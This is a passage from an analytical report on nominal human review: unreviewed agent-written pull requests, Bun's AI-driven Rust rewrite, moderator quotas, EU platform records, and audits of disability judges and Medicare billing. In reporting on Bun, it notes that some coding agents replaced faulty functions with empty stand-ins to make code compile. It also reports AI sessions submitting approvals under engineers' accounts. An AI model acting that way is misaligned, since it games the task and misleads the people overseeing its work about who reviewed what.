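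| Pull requests | Number | No recorded review | AI reviewers only | At least one human reviewer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written by agents, all projects | 33,596 | 61.4% | 22.7% | 15.9% |
| Written by agents, projects with both kinds | 9,616 | 28.9% | 41.0% | 30.1% |
| Written by people, projects with both kinds | 5,574 | 34.5% | 34.7% | 30.8% |

Within the shared projects, people were about as likely to review an agent's change as a person's, so the high overall figure for unreviewed changes seems to depend heavily on which projects use agents. Some of those unreviewed changes may also never have merged, and a developer can read a change without leaving a review on GitHub. Still, Amplifying's *Coding Agents* found that 44.3% of a small sample of 230 agent-written changes merged in May and June 2026 had no human reviewer, which suggests a gap in review.

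In the shared projects, 26% of human comments on agents' changes were instructions to an AI tool, compared with under 2% of those on human-written changes. A reviewer may write an instruction such as "fix the failing test" after reading the change carefully or without reading it at all.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that the only person involved in a change is often the one who set the agent to work. That person is an independent reviewer if we treat the agent as the author, but is checking their own work if we treat it as a tool. Treating the agent as a tool seems more useful when judging whether a second person has checked the change.

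Studies disagree about whether agents' changes get quicker reviews. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* found that agents' changes spend less time in review and get fewer comments, even per line changed. But *Predicting Acceptance and Review Effort in Human and Agent Pull Requests* (2026) found that agents' pull requests had slightly more discussion and a longer median time to merge. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites a study of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds when reviewing AI-generated code.

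A likely reason is that agents' changes fall into two groups. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) found that they tend either to merge at once or to go through repeated revisions and fail. About 28% merge almost instantly, according to Osmani. The average for a sample therefore depends on its mix of the two. An instant merge could be a trivial fix that needed only a glance, or a larger change that nobody read.

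### Rising approval without rising speed

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers become less careful as they get used to agents' work. They followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written changes, for a total of 11,429 reviews over about seven months. Between the first and second half of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Between the first and last tenth, comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79.

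The changes did not get smaller. Approval of human-written changes in the same projects fell over a similar period, so reviewers had not become more lenient overall. The researchers think the best explanation is habituation, in which people inspect less after many good experiences.

A simpler possibility is that the agents improved. Their makers updated them during the study, and the researchers had no direct measure of code quality. The researchers argue that reviewers responding only to better code would approve more but inspect as closely as before. But comments, like overrides, become rarer when the work is good, so better code would produce both more approvals and fewer comments. To distinguish the two explanations, someone would need to re-review the approved changes and check whether more errors had got through.

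A supervisor could not have told from the timing data whether reviewers were spending less time reading. The median time from the opening of a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but most of that time was probably waiting, so reviewers could still have read for less time once they started.

The name on an approval may not show who submitted it. *Who Approved This?* (2026) describes a financial technology startup where AI sessions submitted approvals under engineers' accounts. The lead's account approved 88 of the engineers' changes this way. A rise in one account's approvals there might mean only that its owner had started delegating reviews to AI.

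One engineer had agents review agents' work but still validated the findings. The engineer described the effort as moving "away from reading code and more towards decisions". The engineer found a test that failed in three of five runs on a local computer, although the automated checks had passed. According to the paper, the weakness of this approach is that someone who checks only what an agent found may miss whatever the agent missed.

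### Bun's million-line change

Bun is a widely used program for running JavaScript. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used AI agents to translate its 535,496 lines of code, excluding comments, from Zig to Rust, a language whose compiler prevents many memory errors. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes running about 64 agents at a time and merging the result after 11 days. He works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model he used, so he has an interest in presenting the project favorably. But Willison (2026) inspected a copy of Anthropic's Claude Code program and found independent evidence that the company had shipped the Rust version to users.

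At 400 lines an hour, reading the original would take 1,339 hours, or about 122 hours a day for 11 days. The merged change was larger, adding 1,009,272 lines, and to read them all in 11 days Sumner would have had to read more than one line a second without sleeping. The floor test therefore rules out one person reading every line, and Sumner doesn't claim to have done so.

Sumner relied mainly on Bun's existing tests. They were written in a different language from Bun, so the same tests could check the old version and the new one. On one Linux system, 60,624 tests made nearly 1.4 million checks. Sumner merged the change only after the full suite passed on all six platforms, and he confirmed that the tests were really running. He reports that nobody skipped or deleted any.

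AI agents also reviewed each other's code. At least two agents looked for reasons each change would fail, and they saw the change but not the reasoning of the agent that wrote it. Among other errors, they caught code that compiled but released memory while another part of the program was still using it.

Part of Sumner's work was supervising this process. When he asked the agents to make the code compile, some replaced the faulty functions with empty stand-ins, so he changed the instructions. He checked that the AI reviewers were catching real differences between the two versions, and he read "a lot of the code" himself, side by side with the original.

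By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the translation had introduced, all since fixed. In one, the original code performed a necessary step inside a check. Rust removes that kind of check from the finished program, so the step disappeared too. The two versions looked almost identical, so a person comparing them line by line might well have missed the fault.

The approval would have been nominal if it was supposed to certify that a person had read every line. But Sumner did the work needed to support it if it meant that an engineer had good grounds to believe the new program behaved like the old one. The second standard seems reasonable here, because he examined both the code and the evidence about it and was open about his method. Rajashakher Reddy, by contrast, signed radiology reports that falsely implied he had looked at the images.

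Bun's Rust rewrite doesn't justify merging every large change this way. Gergely argues in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that the rewrite took an extremely robust set of tests and an engineer who knew the code very well. Translating a program is also unusual because the old version shows what the new one should do, whereas the tests for a new feature cover only the behaviour someone thought to specify.

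Bun's pace made it obvious that nobody had read every line, but code can also go unread at an ordinary pace, where it is harder to notice. Osmani describes Kun Chen, a former Meta engineer who works alone and merges about 40 changes a day. Chen has largely stopped reviewing code. He writes detailed plans for his agents and uses an automated system to check their work before it merges. In an eight-hour day, 40 changes would leave 12 minutes for each, enough to read a small change in full.

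## Content moderation: quotas, decision times and platform records

Kun Chen decides how many code changes to merge in a day, but content moderators, who judge whether social media posts break a platform's rules, rarely choose their own workload. Their employer usually sets a quota of items for each shift, which fixes the average time per decision in advance. Very fast work may therefore be what the employer planned.

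### How moderators work

*Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (Barrett, 2020), a report for New York University, described Facebook's moderation system, which relied on about 15,000 moderators, most of them working for outside contractors. Users and software flag suspicious posts, and the system sorts them into queues, such as pornography or hate speech. A moderator takes the next post in the queue and decides whether it should stay up. If software flagged the post, that decision is a sign-off on a machine's suggestion.

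Christopher Gray started in 2017 at CPL, a contractor in Dublin. He told Barrett that he had to average 30 to 60 seconds per decision, a measure the industry calls "average handling time". That came to 600 to 800 items in an eight-hour shift with breaks, and he got through 1,000 when the queue backed up. Facebook said that its contractors did not enforce quotas and encouraged moderators to take as much time as they needed.

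Auditors recheck moderators' decisions and give each moderator an accuracy score. Facebook generally set a goal of 98%. Moderators who made the right decision but chose the wrong reason from a long menu still had an error counted against them. Gray and a former colleague said they lost their jobs because their scores had fallen to the mid-90s.

These scores don't reliably show how carefully moderators reviewed posts. Moderators could dispute an error, and Clifford Jeudy, who worked for a contractor in Florida, estimated that auditors reversed two-thirds of his. At that rate, a first score of 94% would rise to 98%. Nominal review can also produce a high score. If only 1 post in 20 breaks the rules, someone who clicks "ignore" on every post without looking will be right 95% of the time. NRI Affairs' *Hard labour conditions of online moderators* reports a minimum score for moderators in India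 that this would meet.

### Reported workloads

Moderators elsewhere have reported heavier loads than Gray's. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Behind TikTok's boom* (2022) describes a TikTok moderator in Bogotá with a target of 900 videos a day. Workers there who missed their targets could lose a monthly bonus worth up to a quarter of their salary. The University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025) reports that moderators in India routinely received about 1,500 items per shift. The Institute for Human Rights and Business article *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* quotes a moderator who had to get through 700 to 1,000 cases.

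The table compares the time moderators reported having for each item with the time available per item if they worked through the whole shift. The calculation assumes eight hours without breaks, except in Bogotá, where the moderator worked seven hours excluding breaks.

| Work | Items per shift | Seconds available per item | Seconds per item, as reported | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook, Dublin | 600–800 | 36–48 | 30–60 | Barrett |
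| TikTok, Bogotá | 900 | 28 | 15 | Bureau of Investigative Journalism |
| Several platforms, India | 1,500 | 19 | 15–20 | University of Queensland |
| Employer not named | 700–1,000 | 29–41 | 7–12 | IHRB |

The last two columns roughly agree for Dublin and India, but not for the other two. A thousand cases at 12 seconds each would take only 3 hours and 20 minutes. Moderators may have spent the rest of the shift loading items, filling in reasons or waiting for work, or one of the figures may be wrong. All the figures come from moderators' accounts, so they are better evidence of how tight the targets can be than of what is typical.

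### When the employer speeds up the work

*Wellbeing-Centered UX* (2025) notes that researchers often compare moderation to call-centre or assembly-line work. An assembly-line worker's output depends mostly on the speed of the belt.

Valera Zaicev's case shows how large a jump in output an employer can cause. He reviewed posts from the former Soviet republics, at first in Facebook's building in Dublin. His target there was 60 to 80 items a day. Then CPL moved him to another office and the target rose to 350, which cut his time per item from at least six minutes to 82 seconds. Any control chart would have flagged him, but the flag would have shown only that CPL had changed his target. If his colleagues had the same target, comparing him with them would not have shown even that.

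Zaicev told Barrett that quality fell, and that moderators under this kind of pressure tend to leave up material that perhaps should come down. The higher target is a plausible cause, but so is the change of office, because in the second office he could no longer consult Facebook employees who knew the region's slurs and political tensions.

UNI Global Union, a federation of trade unions, surveyed 206 moderators and interviewed more than 40 for *The People Behind the Screens*. A moderator in Tunisia said that daily video targets had more than doubled in a year and that moderators watched videos at double or triple speed to keep up. Another, in Portugal, said some workers handled three or four times as much content as others because the evening shift had more posts and fewer people. A moderator who moved from mornings to evenings could therefore show a large jump in output without any new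 target.

The floor test still works here, but the supervisor should apply it to the quota before any individual moderator. The floor depends on the decision. A moderator can remove a video after seeing one second of a beheading, but has to watch all of a two-minute video to be sure it is harmless, which takes 40 seconds even at triple speed. At 28 seconds per video, the moderator in Bogotá could watch everything in full at normal speed only if the videos averaged less than 28 seconds. If they were longer and he needed to watch most of them to the end, anyone who met the target had to speed up the videos or skip parts. In that case, the employer has built nominal review into the job, and disciplining the fastest moderator would not remove it.

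### Whether speed causes mistakes

Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, conceded in 2018 that moderators got more than a tenth of their decisions wrong. Barrett attributes such errors to the workload and the difficulty of the decisions. That is reasonable, but to separate the two effects, someone would have to compare this error rate with that of moderators who had more time for similar posts.

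Little research of that kind has been published. In NRI Affairs, one of the researchers behind the Indian study asks whether working conditions affect moderators' decisions and answers, "To date, we don't have much data on this." *Towards a Better Modqueue* (2024), a study of how to design moderation queues, develops measures of efficiency, workload and well-being but leaves accuracy for later work.

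The Indian study, *To let content be or not be* (Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas, 2025), drew on interviews with 16 moderators. According to the University of Queensland's summary, they picked items they could judge quickly and left complex ones waiting. On some platforms, they were also more likely to remove a post than make it less visible, because removing it took two steps and reducing its visibility took four. This suggests that time pressure can change which decision a moderator makes, as well as how carefully they make it. But 16 interviews can't show how often that happens or how many more mistakes result.

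*AI Reasoning Effort Mirrors Human Decision Time on Content Moderation Tasks* (Davidson, 2025) provides better evidence about time, though not about accuracy. Davidson showed 1,854 American adults pairs of invented posts and asked which was more likely to break a hate-speech policy. The median choice took 11.2 seconds. People took about 4.5 seconds longer when both posts used the same slur or neither used one. Davidson assigned the posts at random, so the added difficulty of these pairs probably caused the extra time.

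A moderator who needs 15.5 seconds for a hard item and 11 for an easy one could decide 41% more items in the same time after moving from an entirely hard queue to an entirely easy one. The experiment is only a rough guide, because its participants were not trained moderators and chose between two posts instead of ruling on one.

Platforms could settle the question with data many already collect. They would need to give comparable moderators different targets at random, record the time spent on each item, and have auditors who don't know those times judge a sample of the decisions. The sample would have to include posts that moderators left up, since rushed moderators may miss violations as well as remove harmless posts.

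### What platforms must file in the EU

Outsiders can't see handling times, but they can see part of the result. The Digital Services Act, an EU law, requires online platforms to file a "statement of reasons" whenever they restrict a post or an account. The European Commission has published these in a database since September 2023. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), the format now has 35 attributes. Five matter most here:

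- **Automated detection:** whether software found the content (yes or no).
- **Automated decision:** whether software decided what to do about it (not, partially or fully).
- **Content date:** when the user posted the content or opened the account.
- **Application date:** when the platform imposed the restriction.
- **Filing date:** when the platform sent the record to the database.

The delay before the platform acted is the application date minus the content date. If a platform reports huge volumes, almost no delay and no automation, an outsider might conclude that people are approving software's decisions without reading them, or that the platform has misreported its automation.

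The database is poorly suited to proving that human review was nominal. It doesn't identify the moderator or record how long the review took. It also leaves out posts that moderators reviewed and kept, so nobody can calculate an override rate from it.

### X's same-day decisions

Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci (2023), in *The DSA Transparency Database*, audited all 353 million records that eight large social media platforms filed for the database's first 100 days. X, formerly Twitter, stood out by marking all 466,400 of its records as involving no automation and reporting that it acted on every item the day it appeared. The researchers found this very implausible.

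Eight people working at Gray's rate of 600 decisions a shift could account for the volume alone, which is about 4,700 decisions a day.

The delays are much harder to believe, but they don't point clearly to hidden automation either. The calculation uses dates without hours, so a post that appears at 11:59 p.m. and comes down two minutes later has a delay of one day. If posts appeared evenly through the day and X removed each exactly one minute later, about 1 in 1,440, or 324 of X's records, would still show a one-day delay. X reported none, which even very fast software would be unlikely to achieve. X more likely entered the same date in both fields.

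X's own transparency report is stronger evidence against its declaration that it used no automation. For 54 days that partly overlapped with the audit, X reported 56,000 actions on content, 36.5% of them automated, and 2 million on accounts, 74.3% of them automated. It also described software that sometimes acted without human review. The declaration clearly doesn't fit X's moderation as a whole.

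People may still have handled the cases in the records that X filed, because the two sources seem to cover different work. In the transparency report, 95% of the account violations involved spam or platform manipulation. In the database, 99.8% of the records concerned synthetic media, such as AI-generated images, and X classed all of them as illegal content. X may have filed only a type of case that people handled and left out most of the rest. That would be a serious reporting failure, but it would not mean that the moderators' review was nominal.

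### What counts as automated

Other platforms' records also conflicted with their reports. Meta said that software had removed about 47 million items from Facebook without human involvement, 94% of the total, yet in the database it marked nearly all of Facebook's decisions as partially automated and none as fully automated. Trujillo and colleagues suggest that Meta may have chosen this label because people check the software's accuracy, but reasonably object that nobody takes part in the individual removals. TikTok's automated share was instead lower in its report (45% of removals) than in the database (95%), though the two covered periods that only partly overlapped.

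These disagreements matter for anyone looking for nominal review. Suppose software recommends a removal and a person clicks "approve" without looking. One platform might call that decision manual and another partially automated. If a platform switches from the first label to the second, its reported automated share will jump even though its moderators work as before.

### Surges in the records

YouTube restricted 732,400 items on October 5, 2023, compared with a median of 112,800 a day. Nearly all were adverts, and YouTube marked them as involving no automation. At 30 seconds each, reviewing them individually would have filled 763 eight-hour shifts. Google had about 10,000 people reviewing content across its products in 2020, so the floor test can't rule out individual review. But one person's decision to ban an advertiser could also disable thousands of adverts at once, and each would get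 its own record.

In *When Transparency Falls Short*, Tessa, Shahi and colleagues (2026) examined such surges in 1.58 billion records from March to October 2024, comparing eight of the largest peaks with the two weeks on either side. One was another YouTube peak, on September 30, made up mostly of decisions about fraudulent adverts. YouTube marked these decisions as fully manual, unlike those on ordinary days. This is consistent with people shutting down a coordinated scam in bulk, though the records don't prove it.

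Spam waves like this can far outnumber everything else in a count. According to Barrett, Facebook removed 1.9 billion pieces of spam and 1.7 billion fake accounts in the first quarter of 2020, but removed or covered only 107.5 million items of all other kinds. Even a small change in spam could hide a large change in the number of decisions that need careful judgment.

Copies of the same video produce a similar effect. After a gunman live-streamed his attacks on two New Zealand mosques in 2019, users uploaded versions of the video to Facebook more than 1.5 million times, and Jeudy had to remove it repeatedly. A moderator who already knows a video can recognise it in moments, and software that matches copies can remove thousands based on one human decision. Either would raise output sharply without making the original review nominal.

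News can also change what arrives in a queue. A Facebook executive told Barrett that political turmoil in Hong Kong and Iran had increased reports of hate speech and misinformation, and that contractors had moved staff to deal with them. Tessa and colleagues found that moderation on Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn shifted around July 19, 2024, when a faulty software update disabled millions of computers. They suggest the outage increased online activity. That evidence is weak, because they searched for events after finding the dates of the shifts, and some major event happens on almost any day.

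A surge can come from careful work on old posts. On September 11, 2024, LinkedIn removed an unusual number of comments for election misinformation, almost all by manual decision. The comments were about 45 days old, which suggests that moderators were clearing a backlog or carrying out a planned review. The researchers could not explain Facebook's peak on September 29, because it looked the same as the surrounding days in every field they compared.

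Some records are wrong. On May 10, 2024, when TikTok suspended accounts in bulk, it filed more than 12,000 records in which it had apparently moderated content before anyone posted it. These were only about 0.1% of that day's records, but they would have come up first in a search for the fastest decisions.

### The new reporting format

The Commission introduced standard templates for platforms' transparency reports from July 2025 and made small changes to the database to match. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) audited 630 million records from the first six months. X still marked nearly all its decisions as manual and same-day. It reported 20.9 million actions taken on its own initiative under its terms of service but filed no matching records in the database.

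The audit also found long gaps in filing, with X filing nothing on 52 days and TikTok nothing on 36. X's records arrived a median of 31 days after the decision. Anyone counting by filing date would see moderation stop and then surge, even if moderators worked at a steady pace. Counting by application date avoids this if the platform eventually files everything.

Comparisons between the two audits also need care. Pinterest's records per day rose by 52%, from about 603,000 to 919,000, while its records per user rose about fourfold, from about 0.5 in the first audit to about two in the second half of 2025. The 2026 paper calls this odd, but the per-user figure rose faster because the later period was 184 days long instead of 100 and the user count fell from 124 million to 85 million.

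Pinterest marked 99% of its records as partially automated decisions on content that software had not detected, but in its transparency report it attributed most such actions to automation alone. This may be because a person judges one image and software applies the decision to every saved copy. Trujillo and colleagues caution that such conflicts can't show which account is accurate, and they want the Commission to define "solely", "partially" and "non-automated" more precisely.

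## Audits that re-examined the work of people flagged for high output

Outsiders who see a surge in a platform's moderation records can't re-examine the posts, but auditors and economists have taken a second look at people flagged for high output in two large US government programmes. In Social Security, auditors selected disability judges who decided many cases and granted most of them, then reviewed a random sample of their decisions. In Medicare, economists flagged doctors by the working hours their bills implied, and another economist checked the billing data behind the flags. This work comes closest to measuring a false-alarm rate, but it covers people whose output was high for a year or more, not necessarily people whose output had jumped.

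### How Social Security judges work

The Social Security Administration (SSA) pays benefits to people whose medical conditions keep them from substantial work. Claimants denied at the first two stages can appeal to an administrative law judge, who weighs the evidence afresh and usually holds a hearing. Staff draft the decision on the judge's instructions, and the judge edits and signs it.

According to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Oversight of Administrative Law Judge Workload Trends* (2012), judges closed between 1 and 3,620 cases each in the 2010 fiscal year, when the agency asked them to close 500 to 700. A judge who closed 3,620 cases in a 2,000-hour working year would have averaged 33 minutes per case. That may be too little time for a long medical file, but it is enough for a case that the claimant has withdrawn.

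The auditors also looked at the 12 judges with the highest allowance rates (the share of decisions that grant benefits). Nine of them decided more cases than their office colleagues did on average. One likely reason is that the agency expected a fully favourable decision to take about four hours to write and an unfavourable one eight. Seven judges told the auditors that colleagues under pressure to meet the target may have allowed more claims because allowances are easier to process. Exceptions included a judge in Shreveport who had one of the lowest allowance rates in the country but made 1,274 decisions, compared with an office average of 504.

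An allowance overturns the agency's earlier refusal, so a judge who allowed every claim would have an override rate of 100%. Frequent overrides suggest independent judgment in most sign-off work, but here they can be a warning sign, because allowing a claim takes less writing and a claimant who wins has little reason to appeal.

A judge's mix of cases can also raise both output and allowance rate, even if the judge is careful. Judges can decide some strong claims on the written record without a hearing, and these cases are quicker and usually succeed. Some offices sent them to particular judges because others preferred to hold hearings. Three of the 12 high-allowance judges made between 72% and 97% of their decisions without a hearing, while none of their office colleagues made more than 38% that way.

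### The 2014 audit

In January 2014, two members of Congress asked for an investigation of judges who closed many cases and allowed a high share of claims. The Social Security Administration Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with Both High Dispositions and High Allowance Rates* (2014) identifies 44 such judges, about 4% of the total. Each had closed at least 700 cases and allowed at least 85% of claims in at least two fiscal years from 2007 to 2013. The case threshold was mild, since 700 was the top of the range the agency had asked for.

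The 44 judges had allowed about 180,000 claims over the seven years, and the auditors picked 275 of these at random. They thought the judge had given well-supported reasons in 31 cases but not in 216. They couldn't assess the other 28 because files or key documents were missing.

The auditors then sent the 216 doubtful cases to the agency's Division of Quality, which normally checks a sample of allowances before payments start. The division would have left 88 unchanged, corrected details in 15 without overturning the allowance, reversed 5, and sent 108 back to the judge for a new decision. It therefore found 113 allowances (5 plus 108) inadequately supported.

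Cases sent back often end in another allowance. In an earlier review, 27% of the cases that the division returned to these judges ended in refusal or dismissal. The auditors applied that rate to the 108 cases, which gave 29. Adding the 5 reversals made 34, or 13.8% of the 247 cases they could check. They assumed the same 13.8% rate for the 28 cases with missing records, which added 4 and brought the total to 38.

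The same sample therefore gives very different failure rates, depending on the definition of failure.

| Definition of failure | Allowances | Share of the 275 |
|---|---|---|
| The auditors doubted the judge's reasons | 216 | 79% |
| The division found the decision inadequately supported | 113 | 41% |
| The auditors estimated that the claim should have failed | 38 | 14% |
| The division would have refused the claim itself | 5 | 2% |

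Much of the gap between the auditors' findings and the division's probably arose because a badly explained decision can still be right. The division's analysts could find support in the medical records that the judge had failed to set out.

The 14% figure is the most useful of the four, but it is less certain than it looks. Reviewers identified only five claims they would have refused. One was from a 50-year-old with back problems and a mood disorder, who had received $39,816 by August 2014. The other 33 are an estimate, and nobody knows which claims they were. The auditors' headline figure, about $2 billion in questionable payments, rests mostly on that estimate.

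### How other judges' decisions fared

A failure rate for flagged judges is hard to interpret without a rate for other judges. The 2014 audit includes one from the Division of Quality's review of 3,692 allowances from the 2011 fiscal year. The division selected the cases at random from across the country, and regulations barred it from choosing them by judge.

| Result in the 2011 random review | All judges | The 44 flagged judges |
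|---|---|---|
| Division left the decision unchanged | 79% | 65% |
| Division sent the case back | 17% | 32% |
| Division sent the case back and the claim then failed | 4% | 9% |

The flagged judges' allowances were about twice as likely to fail as those of all judges, reviewed by the same division in the same year. This is the audit's best evidence that the flag meant something. The gap between flagged and unflagged judges is probably slightly larger, because the figures for all judges include the 44. Even so, nearly two-thirds of the flagged judges' allowances passed without change, and the division sent back about one in six allowances overall.

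Comparing the 2014 sample directly with the national figures would exaggerate the difference. In that sample the division sent back 44% of the cases the auditors could check (108 of 247), compared with 32% for the same judges in the random review. The sample covered more years and included paper files, which the random review left out. The division also knew the auditors had already questioned every case it received, which may have made it stricter.

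### Whether the judges had read the files

The auditors tested decisions, so their results can't show directly whether a judge had examined the evidence. A judge can read the whole file and still explain the decision badly, or allow a claim without reading the file and be right because the claimant is disabled.

The flagged judges' error rate can be roughly compared with chance, as in educational testing. Judges allowed an average of 67% of claims in 2010. If that average was about right, a judge who allowed every claim without reading it would be wrong about a third of the time. The estimate for the flagged judges is lower, at 14%, but this is weak evidence that they really reviewed the claims. The division asked whether the evidence supported an allowance, and in a borderline case it may support either result, so many unread allowances would pass that test.

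Readers also can't tell from the results how many of the 44 flags were false alarms. The auditors sampled between 1 and 19 cases per judge, an average of about 6, and did not publish results for each judge, so a few very careless judges could account for most of the failures, or all 44 could be somewhat worse than average. The agency had taken action against 15 of the 44 since 2007, but that number doesn't measure how many flags were justified, because the actions ranged from training to termination and some were for misconduct.

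The number of judges who met the rule fell from 32 in 2009 to 7 in 2013, and the auditors found quality problems in a smaller share of decisions in the later years. The agency limited new cases to 1,200 per judge in 2012 and 960 in 2013, which may have made judges more careful. But the agency was also reviewing more of their decisions, and 18 of the 44 judges had left by October 2014, so the limits may not be the only reason quality improved.

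### Judges flagged for allowance rates alone

Eleven years later, the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Administrative Law Judges with the Highest and Lowest Allowance Rates* (2025) examined 24 judges from the 2023 fiscal year, selected for their extreme allowance rates regardless of output. Twelve had allowed between 88% and 95% of claims, and the other twelve between 6% and 21%. The auditors concluded that the decisions were generally accurate because, for most of the judges, the agency's Appeals Council had agreed with more than 70% of the decisions it reviewed. They wrote that an extreme allowance rate does not in itself indicate error.

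Together, the two audits suggest that high output combined with a high allowance rate is a better flag than a high allowance rate alone. Judges may allow many claims because of how they interpret medical evidence or because of the kinds of injury common in their area, but neither reason would make them fast. Not reading the files could make a judge both fast and generous. However, a docket full of strong claims that need no hearing would do the same, so the two signs are not independent, and a supervisor who multiplied their likelihood ratios together would overstate the evidence against the judge.

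The contrast between the audits is also weakened by the limited evidence of accuracy in 2025. The Appeals Council had reviewed between 2 and 159 decisions per judge. It also hears appeals from claimants who are unhappy with the result. A judge in Greensboro, North Carolina, allowed 95% of 244 claims and refused only 13 people. For such a judge, the agreement rate may mostly reflect the refusals, even though it is the allowances that a supervisor would doubt.

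Agreement of just over 70% isn't obviously good, either. In the 2011 random review, the Division of Quality left unchanged 79% of allowances by all judges and 65% of those by the flagged judges. The agency had also reviewed 12 of the 24 judges more closely and identified problems such as findings without substantial evidence, but the auditors did not check whether those criticisms were right.

Judges closed an average of 301 cases in 2023, down from 489 in 2010, and their average allowance rate fell from 67% to 57%. No judge closed more than 609 cases in 2023, so the 2014 rule would have flagged nobody. Generous judges no longer stood out for speed, as only 3 of the 12 with the highest allowance rates decided more cases than their office colleagues did on average.

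None of these audits selected judges on output alone, so they don't show how well output works as a flag by itself. To find out, the agency could randomly sample decisions from judges with high output only, high allowance rates only, both, or neither. Reviewers would assess the decisions without knowing which group each came from.

### How 90 days of care became 90 operations

Unlike the Social Security auditors, who could at least treat each closed case as one case, the economists who studied Medicare could not assume that each billed service was one service. As described earlier, Fang and Gong flagged doctors whose bills implied more than 100 hours of work a week, and Matsumoto's corrections removed well over half of the flags. The largest problem was how the data counted services.

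Cataract surgery, in which a surgeon replaces the clouded lens of the eye, shows how a count can go wrong:

1. One billing code covers both the operation and the 90 days of care that follow it.
2. The surgeon may hand the follow-up care to someone else, such as an optometrist, who bills under the same code with a marker meaning "aftercare only".
3. In the box for quantity, some practitioners enter 1, while others enter the number of days, up to 90.
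4. Medicare's public data file adds up the quantities for each practitioner and code, but leaves out the marker.
5. Fang and Gong multiplied that total by the time needed for a complete operation.

Medicare assigns each service work units based on its time and difficulty. Matsumoto calculated that 90 days of follow-up care is worth about 1.7 units, while 90 complete operations are worth 766.8. The method could therefore credit a practitioner with about 450 times the work they billed for.

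The payments confirm that these practitioners were not charging for extra operations. On aftercare claims for the most common cataract code, flagged practitioners entered an average quantity of 39, compared with 10 for other busy practitioners. Medicare paid the flagged practitioners an average of $56 and the others $51. According to Matsumoto, the choice between entering 1 and 90 seems to have depended mainly on what the company that processed claims in each area preferred. The Mississippi Optometric Association now tells its members to enter 1.

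Optometrists made up about 2% of the busy practitioners in Fang and Gong's original results but 25% of those flagged in 2012, a clue that the flags might reflect how their work was counted. When flags cluster in one occupation or team, a supervisor should check how the organisation counts that group's work before questioning anyone in it.

Matsumoto also looked at 199 flagged practitioners who had billed for common eye procedures and who were no longer flagged in more detailed claims data. In the public file, they averaged 2,738 of these procedures on about 70 patients each. When Matsumoto counted no more than one procedure per patient per day, only 5 of the 199 still exceeded 100 hours a week.

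Two other kinds of overcounting affected other specialties. When several doctors shared a procedure, the method credited each of them with all of it. When one doctor performed two procedures in one session, the method counted the preparation and aftercare twice, although much of that work overlaps. Matsumoto adjusted for this using Medicare's payment rules. For example, Medicare pays half the usual rate for a second procedure, so Matsumoto counted half the time. Nobody has measured whether that is accurate, and Matsumoto acknowledges that the adjustment may be too large or too small.

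### Errors in the assumed times

Fang and Gong took some of their times from an interim report by the Urban Institute, a research organisation, believing that researchers had recorded them by watching doctors at work. The institute had not collected any data at that point, and the times in the report came from surveys of doctors, who have an incentive to report long times because their pay depends on them. The institute later timed 60 of a planned 112 procedures, at just three sites, and measured only the procedure itself.

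A typo in the code made the estimated times even longer. Fang and Gong had meant to protect efficient doctors by using the lowest of several time estimates for each service. The typo left out one of those estimates for many services, so the lowest remaining one was sometimes too high.

Matsumoto corrected the times and counts separately and then together, using the scaled-up 5% sample described earlier.

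| Correction | Doctors above 100 hours a week | Doctors above 168 hours a week |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,614 | 748 |
| Times only | 1,903 | 557 |
| Counts only | 1,514 | 219 |
| Both | 975 | 150 |

Correcting the counts removed 42% of the flags at 100 hours, while correcting the times removed 27%. Among doctors who appeared to work more hours than a week contains, correcting the counts removed 71% of the flags, while correcting the times removed only 26%. The totals that looked most like proof of false billing were therefore the most likely to come from a counting error. A supervisor who sees an impossibly high total should first check what the system counted as one item.

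### Fang and Gong's reply

In their reply, Fang and Gong accepted that they had made errors but argued that these had limited effects. With the times corrected, flagged doctors still differed from others in the same ways. For example, they chose more expensive codes when the extra payment was large.

Fang and Gong objected mainly to Matsumoto's 5% sample. They explain in the appendix that a doctor who actually billed for 100 hours a week could easily come out at 90 or 110 in a scaled-up sample, so some doctors would gain or lose a flag by chance. Of the 2,614 doctors flagged in Matsumoto's uncorrected sample, 743 had not been flagged in the original study. Matsumoto also scaled up by payments, which cover a doctor's running costs as well as time. The share of the payment that reflects work varies from 32% for radiology to 62% for consultations and similar visits.

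These are fair reasons to doubt the exact size of Matsumoto's correction. They don't justify the flags on the 199 eye-care practitioners, because Matsumoto recalculated their hours from the same public file that Fang and Gong had used, so sampling didn't affect the result.

The reanalysis in the appendix corrected the times but left the faulty counts in place. As a result, optometrists rose to 31% of the doctors flagged for 2012. The original method had flagged 71 pathologists, who examine tissue samples. The new method flagged only one, because it assigned time to just one of their services. The others were cleared without anyone looking at their work.

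The original study's supporting comparison of hourly pay has the same weakness, because it uses the same faulty hours as the flag. Flagged doctors received about $43 less from Medicare per implied hour than other doctors in the same region, which Fang and Gong took as a sign that the flagged doctors had overstated their work. But counting a $56 aftercare payment as 39 operations would also produce very low pay per hour, so the comparison can't distinguish false billing from miscounting.

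Fang and Gong compared their results with an independent source, Medicare's annual audit of a random sample of claims. Services that were common among flagged doctors were only slightly more likely to fail that audit, with a correlation of 0.13, where 1 would be perfect agreement. This is weak evidence either way because the comparison is between types of service rather than individual doctors.

Their strongest point is that Medicare's investigators have the complete claims, including the aftercare markers, so they could avoid most of the miscounting. With those data, the method would be a reasonable way to choose whom to audit, which is all Fang and Gong proposed. They had warned in the original paper that a flag is not definite evidence of fraud.

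The fall from 2,614 flags to 975 shows how many flags depended on faulty data. It is not quite a false-alarm rate, because nobody has audited the remaining 975 doctors to see how many had billed falsely. Losing a flag also doesn't clear a doctor, since someone can bill for work they never did and still report plausible weekly hours.

### Optometrists in nursing homes

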